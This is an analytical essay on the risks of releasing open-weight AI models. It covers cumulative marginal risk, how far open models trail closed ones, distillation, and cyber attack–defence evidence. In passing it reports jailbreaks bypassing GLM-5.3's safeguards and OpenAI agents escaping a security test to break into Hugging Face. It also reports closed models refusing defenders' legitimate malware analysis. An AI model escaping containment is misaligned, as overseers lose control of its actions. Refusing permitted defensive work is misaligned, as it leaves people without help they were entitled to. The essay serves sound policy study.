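Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk compound. If the yearly harm from misuse of all public models starts at 100, and five developers in turn each release a model that raises it by 10%, it rises to 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 and finally 161.1, which is 61% above the start. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 10% to the existing risk. After *n* releases that each raise the harm by a fraction *g*, it has grown by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*n*. At 10% per release, it more than doubles after eight releases.

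Perhaps nobody would have approved a single release that raised the harm by 61%, but in this example the harm rises that much without anyone having to approve such a release. Wallace and colleagues see the same danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Errors in measurement make the problem worse. If evaluators treat any increase smaller than their margin of error as no increase, a model that adds 4% passes as adding nothing, but ten such models in succession add 48%. Moving the baseline also rewards developers for releasing second. A model that looks too dangerous today may look acceptable next month, once a competitor has released something similar. OpenAI didn't cause the shift in its own comparison, but a developer could choose to wait for a competitor to release first.

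The objection assumes that the additions to risk last and keep growing, but they may not. Once attackers have all the help they can use for a particular crime, a better model doesn't help them further. Defences may also improve between releases and reduce the total risk. Tse and colleagues allow for this by counting society's resilience when they set limits, so a model too dangerous to release one year might be acceptable later. Whether harm is accumulating is therefore an empirical question, but a developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessors cannot answer it, because each comparison treats the risk from earlier releases as part of the baseline.

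### Fixed baselines, cumulative limits and absolute limits

One remedy is to compare every release with the same fixed baseline, such as the models that were public on a certain date. Suppose developers agree not to release any model that raises harm more than 25% above that baseline. In the example, the first two releases pass, at 10% and 21%, and the third fails, at 33%. But if somebody ignores the agreement and releases the third model anyway, another developer with an equally capable model would also fail the test. Withholding that model would then give up the benefits of release while preventing very little harm.

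A cumulative limit handles that case better. Evaluators still compare each model with what is already public, but they add up the increases and stop when the sum reaches the limit. The third release in the example fails as before, and a later copy of it may pass because it adds nothing to the sum. But somebody has to keep the count for the whole industry. If each of the five developers counts only its own releases, each has used 10 to 15 points of its 25 and the total still rises by 61%. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether to change the threshold in light of the cumulative trend in capabilities, but they don't give a number. Zhang points out that evaluators find it difficult even to agree on shared baselines, which any common count would need.

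Developers can also set an absolute limit and release nothing above it, whatever is already public. OpenAI used its High level this way. Tse and colleagues propose suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line", their term for an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological threats or cyber attacks. They would set lower limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones because developers lose control of models whose weights they release. An absolute limit stops small increases from accumulating past a certain point, even if nobody counts them. It doesn't restrict releases below that point, so all five releases in the example would have passed a limit of 170.

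An absolute limit also requires tests that can show that a model is below it. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic said that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer with full access to its own model can't rule this out, limits based on capability will either block many safe models or depend a good deal on judgement.

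The effect of using both an absolute limit and a test of marginal risk depends on how developers combine them. If a model has to pass both, the risk from successive releases cannot build up past the limit. If a low marginal risk can excuse a model that is above the limit, then once one developer ignores the limit, others can exceed it too by showing that their models add little further risk, and the total risk starts building up again. The stricter rule will sometimes hold back a model that would have added no risk.

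### How the choice of baseline changes the result

Kapoor and colleagues don't specify a single baseline for comparison, and mention closed models, older technologies and hypothetical alternatives. The choice of baseline can determine whether a release is found to add risk, as the tests of gpt-oss in biology show.

| Baseline | Evidence on fine-tuned gpt-oss | What the release seems to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
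| Open models before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 | Three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests | A modest amount |
| Open models including those two | Another open model at or near its level on most tests | Little |
| A closed model whose safeguards attackers can defeat | Generally below o3 without refusals | Little or nothing |
| A closed model whose safeguards hold | Above experts on questions about creating threats, where OpenAI's released models refuse and score about zero | A great deal |
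| No AI | Above strong experts in practical knowledge, below them at correcting laboratory procedures | Uncertain, possibly a great deal |

The two rows on closed models differ most. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses, which in effect assumes that a capable attacker can get past o3's safeguards. That is a reasonable upper bound, but it leaves out the control a developer keeps over a hosted model even after it is jailbroken. OpenAI (2024) stressed the value of such control in a submission to the US government about open weights. It described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. Kapoor and colleagues caution against the opposite mistake of assuming that a closed model is safe, and ask evaluators to check how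 well its safeguards work. The realistic baseline lies somewhere between the two rows, and its position also depends on the field. In the cyber tests, the ordinary version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so nearly all protection there would have had to come from monitoring.

A baseline without AI has the advantage of staying fixed as new models are released, so comparisons with it capture everything that models have added so far. Using it properly means comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that did this for biological attacks and found no significant advantage from having the model, but those studies tested much weaker models. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss instead compared the model's test scores with those of experts. A novice may still lack the practical skill to carry out a knowledgeable model's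 advice.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single developer cannot remove the models that others have released, so it should compare its own release with what attackers could otherwise obtain, including jailbroken closed models and open models that are about to appear. On that comparison, OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing gpt-oss. A government, or a group of developers agreeing on a common rule, can influence many releases, so it should compare the combined effect of those releases with a future in which developers withhold the models. Finding that each model added little risk on its own is not enough for that decision.

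## Whether withholding a model delays access to its capabilities

Withholding a model keeps its capabilities from the public only until someone else releases an equally good one. The third premise is that this will take long enough to matter. People who favour release often reply that someone else will publish an equivalent model anyway, so a developer that holds back loses users and protects nobody. This reply is sound only if another developer is close behind and will also release its model. Tests against today's models can't settle the dispute, because the reply is a forecast about the next few months.

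### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offering it first as a hosted service and promising the weights by 27 July. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that on standard tests K3 typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading closed models. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to those tests at some expense to its general ability. He still thought the release would change a great deal, because most ideas for governing AI depend on a few companies controlling who can use the best models.

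Outsiders could test K3 during those eleven days, but only Moonshot could decide whether to go ahead. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published joint results. They had K3 attack a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for the previous strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before.

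K3 did worse at turning known flaws in Chrome's browser engine into working attacks. It scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the US models achieved it on about 20. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then released the weights.

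Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the Chinese advances had increased the pressure on American companies and left US policymakers with a major choice. If a Beijing start-up could publish a model as close to the best closed ones as K3 appeared to be, American developers could reasonably ask what they were achieving by withholding their own. The answer depends on how close K3 really was, and the hacking results suggest a larger gap than the standard tests do.

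### How far open models trail closed ones

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes two ways to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. The backward lag is how long ago closed models were as good as the best open model is now. The forward lag is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs the forward lag, but that is a forecast, so published figures usually give the backward lag.

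The time since a closed model reached an open-weight model's score can differ a good deal from the time the open-weight developer needs to catch up with the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 was nine points ahead on the same index, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't measure how long Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, would need to close that gap.

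Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index and publishes narrower comparisons in *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, also covers hacking. According to a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, compares open models with closed ones on an early index that he keeps fixed. The highest recent figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

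| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
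| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models in general, with no stated method | Up to 9 months |
| HeadTopics, December 2026 | Raschka's fixed index, on the day of each release | About 2 to 6 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, which requires a model to carry out a long plan, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests. Both kinds show a smaller gap than AISI found in internal tests of open models from 2025, when those models trailed by six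 to ten months. But two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled its data many times and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. That rule gives a lag of four months. With the same data, the lag is six months if the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the closed model's.

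The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Raschka's range describes the lag on release days, when it is shortest, whereas Epoch AI averages it over every day, including those between releases.

The choice of tests may matter most when measuring the gap between open and closed models. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap, because they are often run through third-party hosts, some of which may run open models badly. Epoch AI also notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. ChinaTalk's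 *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

Gaps in score are harder still to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the current index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28%. The same models score 337 and 368 on Raschka's fixed index, a gap of 8%. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which index it comes from, and none of these figures can be converted into a lag in months.

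Open models' lower cost can shorten the lag in practice. AISI allowed every model the same amount of text per attempt, but an attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

Evidence is mixed on whether the lag is widening. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggests that tighter controls could extend it to nine. It also cites Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, apparently the one from October, which covers only cyber capabilities. On Raschka's index, however, the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range for late 2026, with the higher end more likely for cyber capabilities.

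### Chips and distillation

Chinese developers release most of the leading open-weight models, so the lag depends partly on what slows them down. ChinaTalk reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power. On past trends, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The measured lag is shorter, and the institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months, though the evidence for this is scarce.

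Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). The dispute concerns companies that distill other developers' models without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

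Some writers doubt that distillation explains much of China's progress. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that another model's outputs give a developer a useful start in training a model to reason, but are far from the main source of progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that could copy a rival's innovations instantly would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival moved further ahead. If these arguments are right, blocking distillation will add less to the lag than the Institute for Progress's estimate implies.

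American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But when a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can still record each action it takes, and ChinaTalk notes that programming is where Chinese developers seem to have copied most. The US government has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases as a result.

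Releasing a model's weights removes the limits on distilling it. Anyone can run the model privately, read all its reasoning and collect as many answers as they can afford. The American developer Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. A release can therefore help other developers produce their own models sooner.

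### What one developer's restraint buys

Suppose a developer could release a new model in January. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding the new one does not delay public access to its capabilities. If the nearest rival is five months behind and will release its own model, withholding delays access until June. If that rival keeps its model closed and the next rival, nine months behind, releases one, the delay is nine months.

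The effect is larger if rivals would have built on the withheld model. For example, with the January weights they could have released something better still by November, but without them they need until the following February. Withholding the weights then delays the first capability by five months and the next one by three. Selling hosted access reduces the second delay, because rivals can still distil from the service. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies delayed releasing their models in any form by six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two groups might hardly change.

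The measured lag between open and closed models is a fair guide to how long Anthropic or OpenAI would delay access by withholding a model, since their best models are ahead of anything public, but a poor one for Moonshot, whose nearest competitors also release their weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and by 16 October Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models on its cyber index. Withholding Kimi K3 in late July would therefore have delayed public access to that level of hacking skill by less than three months.

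"Someone else will release it" is therefore a much better argument for a developer with moderately capable models than for one with the most capable models. The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers each release a dangerous model because they expect the other four to do so, all five predictions will be correct, even if none of the developers would have been the first to release one.

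### One optimist among many

Developers who want to avoid harm can still produce a harmful release, because any one of them can decide for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers have equally capable models that are too dangerous to release. Despite careful testing, each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. To keep the chance of a release to 5% with five developers, each would need an error rate of about 1%.

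When any of five developers can release a model, the most optimistic one decides the outcome, so a dangerous model is more likely to be released than any single developer's record would suggest. The same arrangement helps when the model is safe. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding a safe model, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000, and the public almost certainly gets the benefits.

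In practice, developers' mistakes are correlated. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance of a harmful release then falls back towards 10%, but all five would release at once. Sharing different kinds of evidence helps more, because a developer that finds its model safe can ask why four others with similar models have held back. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous to begin with, and each developer independently judges correctly nine times in ten, one verdict of "safe" against four of "dangerous" makes the odds 729 to 1 that the model is dangerous.

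A developer's decision to withhold a model is evidence of danger only if danger was the reason. A company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, so its decision is weak evidence of its test results. Developers would learn more from each other's test results than from each other's release decisions.

### What a delay is worth

A delay of a few months helps if defenders can use the time to prepare. Suppose they learn from a closed model in January that a certain kind of attack has become easy, and the necessary repairs will take eight months. Attackers would have eight months before the repairs were finished if the weights were public from the start, but only three if an equivalent open model arrived in June. A ten-month delay would prevent the problem entirely, but its last two months would keep people from using the model without adding any protection.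 AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, which leaves open how well they use it.

If developers always wait five months before releasing a model's weights, the public receives each new capability five months late, including the useful ones, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. A defence that takes three years to build will still be unfinished when the weights come out. Delay therefore helps most with problems that people can fix quickly once they know about them, and less with those that need new laboratories or new laws.

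By contrast, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the steady lag of about six months will give some warning of what open models will be able to do, and that it would be a mistake to spend political effort on banning them now. It reasons that governments dislike preparing for threats but react strongly after the first harm, and that the first AI-assisted attacks will probably be small. It acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare that a small one might not come before a large one. A government that reacted to an attack also could not recall the model used in it.

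### Why shared restraint holds or fails

If developers hold back together, the delay lasts until one of them stops or someone outside the group catches up. Dario Amodei acknowledges in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", a view on which no lead is large enough for companies to start holding back.

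An agreement not to release weights is easier to monitor than an agreement to train more slowly, because releases are public. But a release can't be undone, and the incentive to break the agreement grows as more developers comply, because the last company still releasing strong models attracts the users the others have turned away. Those users matter especially to smaller companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and open weights have made their models popular abroad.

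Chinese developers sometimes delay or restrict access to their models. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, although the weights were public by mid-October. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a hosted service. DeepSeek's new review committee could delay some of its releases, and China's draft export rules may affect whether its companies keep releasing their best models. Each developer that withholds or delays a model gives the others more reason to do the same, because fewer rivals remain that could release a similar model sooner.

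A developer can also withhold a model only until an equally capable one is public. This delays access for as long as the developer's own restraint can, and lets people have the model's benefits after that. But under this rule, one mistaken release allows other developers to release equally capable models, and a company eager to release has an incentive to be lax in judging which models are equal.

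## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights

Anyone can download released weights, including the people who protect computer networks and develop vaccines. The fourth premise is that attackers still gain more from them than defenders do. In the earlier sum, *h* is the harm that access adds each month, minus what defenders gain. Suppose a release lets criminals do $10 million more damage a month but helps security teams prevent $12 million. Then *h* is negative and the release makes people safer, even though criminals use the model every day. Reports of misuse leave out the damage that defenders prevent.

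### What tips the balance

The balance between attack and defence depends on the kind of harm as well as on the model, partly because defenders can repair some weaknesses faster than others. A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers overnight. A vaccine takes longer, because researchers have to run trials, factories produce doses, and clinics inject people one at a time.

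Whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. A bank that stops 99 of every 100 fraudulent payments can absorb the loss from the one it misses. But if even one of 100 engineered viruses gets past a defence, the result may be a catastrophe, because the virus spreads by itself.

Release also changes the number of people on each side. Suppose a million people download a model, and ten of them have the intent and skill to use it in a deadly attack. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. The other 999,990 people offset this only if their work makes such attacks less likely to succeed, and most of them will be doing unrelated work. With software, however, a few of them can do a lot for defense, because one volunteer who fixes a widely used program protects everyone who installs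 the fix.

### The attacks on 14 countries

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The targets were in at least 14 countries and included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. A human operator set the goals and stepped in at important points, while the agents decided which commands to run. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek's model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

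CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions, so its account of how the group worked is unusually detailed. The extent of the damage is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports about 140 compromised organisations, but this total includes intrusions that CrowdStrike inferred with only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

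The agents mainly added speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. For example, the agents got into a Greek government body's email using authentication keys from a 2022 copy of its directory. The organisation had probably not changed the keys since.

The security firm Kaspersky found a similar pattern in a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, looked around for a day and waited two weeks. After installing the agent, they took over the network's main administrator accounts within three to four days. Kaspersky concluded that these attacks did not yet pose fundamentally new problems for detection, because the model runs on the attacker's server and the victim's computer shows the usual signs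 of a break-in.

### How much of this harm open weights added

Vapor Panda had been attacking governments and companies since 2021, so it would have done some of this harm without AI, and it could have done more of it with a closed model. Suppose the group could have attacked 20 organisations in 11 days by hand, and 150 with a closed model whose safeguards it had to keep evading. Open weights would then account for 50 of the 200 attacks. These numbers are invented, and CrowdStrike's findings do not include real ones, but other evidence gives some idea of how easily attackers could switch.

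ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Other attackers have used those companies' products. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a hacking-software company that consulted ChatGPT about decrypting messages stolen from a Western think tank. Another group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to move around inside a Taiwanese technology firm's systems. The security company Deepwatch found a campaign that combined Claude Code with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

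Vapor Panda may not have used downloaded weights. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, and neither Help Net Security nor iTnews reports which the group used. If the group used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the accounts. The attacks would then be evidence of poor supervision by the company, and would provide little evidence about the danger of releasing weights.

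There is some evidence that open weights make a difference to attackers. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, said in the NDTV article, which draws on Bloomberg News reporting, that Chinese hackers choose DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. He said they also want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to bypass. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. This before-and-after comparison doesn't include similar groups that went without AI, so some of the increase may have other causes.

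TeamT5's researchers had not recorded any incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful open model, and believe it costs too much for hackers to run. A more capable release may therefore help well-funded attackers first and others only as computing becomes cheaper. Attackers also still do much of the work themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an operator who had DeepSeek search for targets and start attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from flaws that the operator exploited by hand.

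Some of the danger also comes from programs such as ARTEX. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, makes this point to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The software around a model can let it run code and open files, and withholding the next model doesn't remove software that is already public. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

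### What GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 offer an attacker

Laboratory tests can compare models more directly. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

The second result may be less alarming than it sounds, because the exploit tasks did not state a malicious purpose and security teams also write exploits, to show that a flaw is serious enough to need urgent repair. A model that never refuses such work helps both attackers and defenders. The result does show that GLM-5.2's trained refusals were little obstacle to an attacker who avoided saying what the exploit was for, but it does not measure how many attackers lacked another way to get the same help.

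Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3, in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in tests on flaws in Chrome's browser engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On another set of 100 tasks that Anthropic designed, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in four and GLM-5.2 in none.

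Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, it chose the tests, and it benefits if customers believe that a cheaper rival is dangerous. However, Fasano and colleagues cite a separate assessment by the US government's testing centre, which also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. They also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

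The comparison with GLM-5.2 is the most useful part of the study for judging a release. Attackers could already download GLM-5.2, and Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. An attacker who could not jailbreak a leading closed model therefore gained an ability from GLM-5.3. But the tests took place on isolated systems, and a 4% success rate on difficult tasks is not enough to predict how many more break-ins will occur.

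### Hugging Face's investigation

Defenders have benefited from models that refuse less. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose staff then had to analyze the malicious code. CBS News reported that closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked this work because their safeguards misclassified it as an attempted attack. Hugging Face completed the analysis with an open-weight model, which Axios identifies as GLM-5.2.

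This is a single case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. It is still good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose developer cannot switch off their access or block their requests, but poor evidence that they need more capable open models. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because it would carry out the requests, not because it was the most capable model. CAISI found it significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed models. Z.ai released it on 16 June, about a month before the break-in became public. If Z.ai had stopped releasing weights after GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could still have run the same investigation.

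Closed developers could also have helped by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Foerster told Hall that special access is much harder to get for academics who study attacks than for those who study defences. A small company may not have time to apply during a break-in, and a victim of OpenAI's agents might reasonably prefer not to need OpenAI's permission to investigate those agents.

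### The adaptation buffer

Withholding weights lengthens what Helen Toner calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Defenders can use this time to prepare.

Mythos Preview gives an idea of what defenders can do with the buffer before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and offered it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, so the buffer lasted four to five months, towards the lower end of the lag that AISI measured for hacking. Somebody still has to repair each flaw, and users then have to install the repairs.

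Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that the company also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights. Axios adds that Z.ai offered to scan software for the people who maintain it.

A simplified example shows what such delays achieve. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same file-transfer program, which contains a serious flaw. On day 0, selected defenders get a closed model that can find the flaw. Every 30 days after the developer publishes a fix, half of the organisations still vulnerable install it.

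| Day | What happens | Organisations still vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Selected defenders get the closed model | 10,000 |
| 30 | They find the flaw and tell the program's developer | 10,000 |
| 75 | The developer publishes a repair | 10,000 |
| 105 | Organisations continue to install it | 5,000 |
| 135 | An equally capable open model comes out | 2,500 |
| 165 | Organisations continue to install the repair | 1,250 |

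If attackers can first exploit the flaw on day 135, they have 2,500 possible targets. If the weights had been public from day 0, and attackers had found the flaw as quickly as defenders did, they could have attacked all 10,000 organisations for 45 days before any repair existed. A two-week buffer would have ended on day 14, before anyone had found the flaw. Even if a warning from Z.ai had produced a repair on the first day, 72% of the organisations would still have been vulnerable two weeks later. A two-week buffer is more useful for programs that update themselves, because almost every user may have the repair within days.

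The repair also creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer changed, and then they only have to write the exploit. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. If an already public open model could do the same with the file-transfer program, attacks could begin on day 76, with nearly 9,800 organisations still vulnerable. Withholding the newer model would have protected them until the repair came out, but after that their safety would depend on how fast they installed it.

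The example is optimistic in other ways. Some organisations never install a repair, just as the Greek government body apparently never changed its keys. Attackers may also find a flaw before anyone else does. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reported a 42% increase in flaws that attackers exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed.

### Whether defenders need the newest model

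The technology companies' open letter of July 2026 argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use to detect, simulate and respond to threats. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists CrowdStrike among the signatories. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and that the opposite seemed to him at least as likely.

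Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An existing open model can find 60 of them, and a new model can find the same 60 and 15 more. If both sides have only the existing model, defenders can repair all 60 flaws that attackers could find with it. If only attackers get the new model, they can find 15 flaws that defenders cannot. If both sides get it on the same day, defenders have to repair those 15 before attackers use them.

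The letter is therefore right that defenders need the new model once attackers have it. This does not show that giving the model to both sides is better than giving it to neither, or to defenders first. That depends on whether attackers will get the capability anyway. A government that trains its own models will get it, so withholding open weights may only weaken that government's targets, but a criminal group that relies on downloads will have to wait for another developer to release a similar model.

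Existing open models do much of what defenders need. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 roughly level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Even without a model like Mythos, researchers can find many of the bugs it finds, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. The security firm Aisle, assessing its own product, claimed that it had beaten Mythos in several tests.

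The gap was much wider in writing exploits. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. If the older open model is nearly as good as the leaders at investigation but far behind at exploitation, a new release that closes the gap adds more to attack than to defence. This inference is tentative because different organisations ran the tests on different tasks. GLM-5.3 also helped Anthropic's researchers find previously unknown flaws in a browser engine and in wireless and graphics drivers, which the software's makers would want to repair.

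Many of Vapor Panda's targets needed better security routines more than a better model. CrowdStrike advised organisations to change keys and passwords after any suspected leak, update internet-connected devices, and run monitoring software on every machine. An existing open model could help a small team with some of this work, such as checking settings or sorting through alerts.

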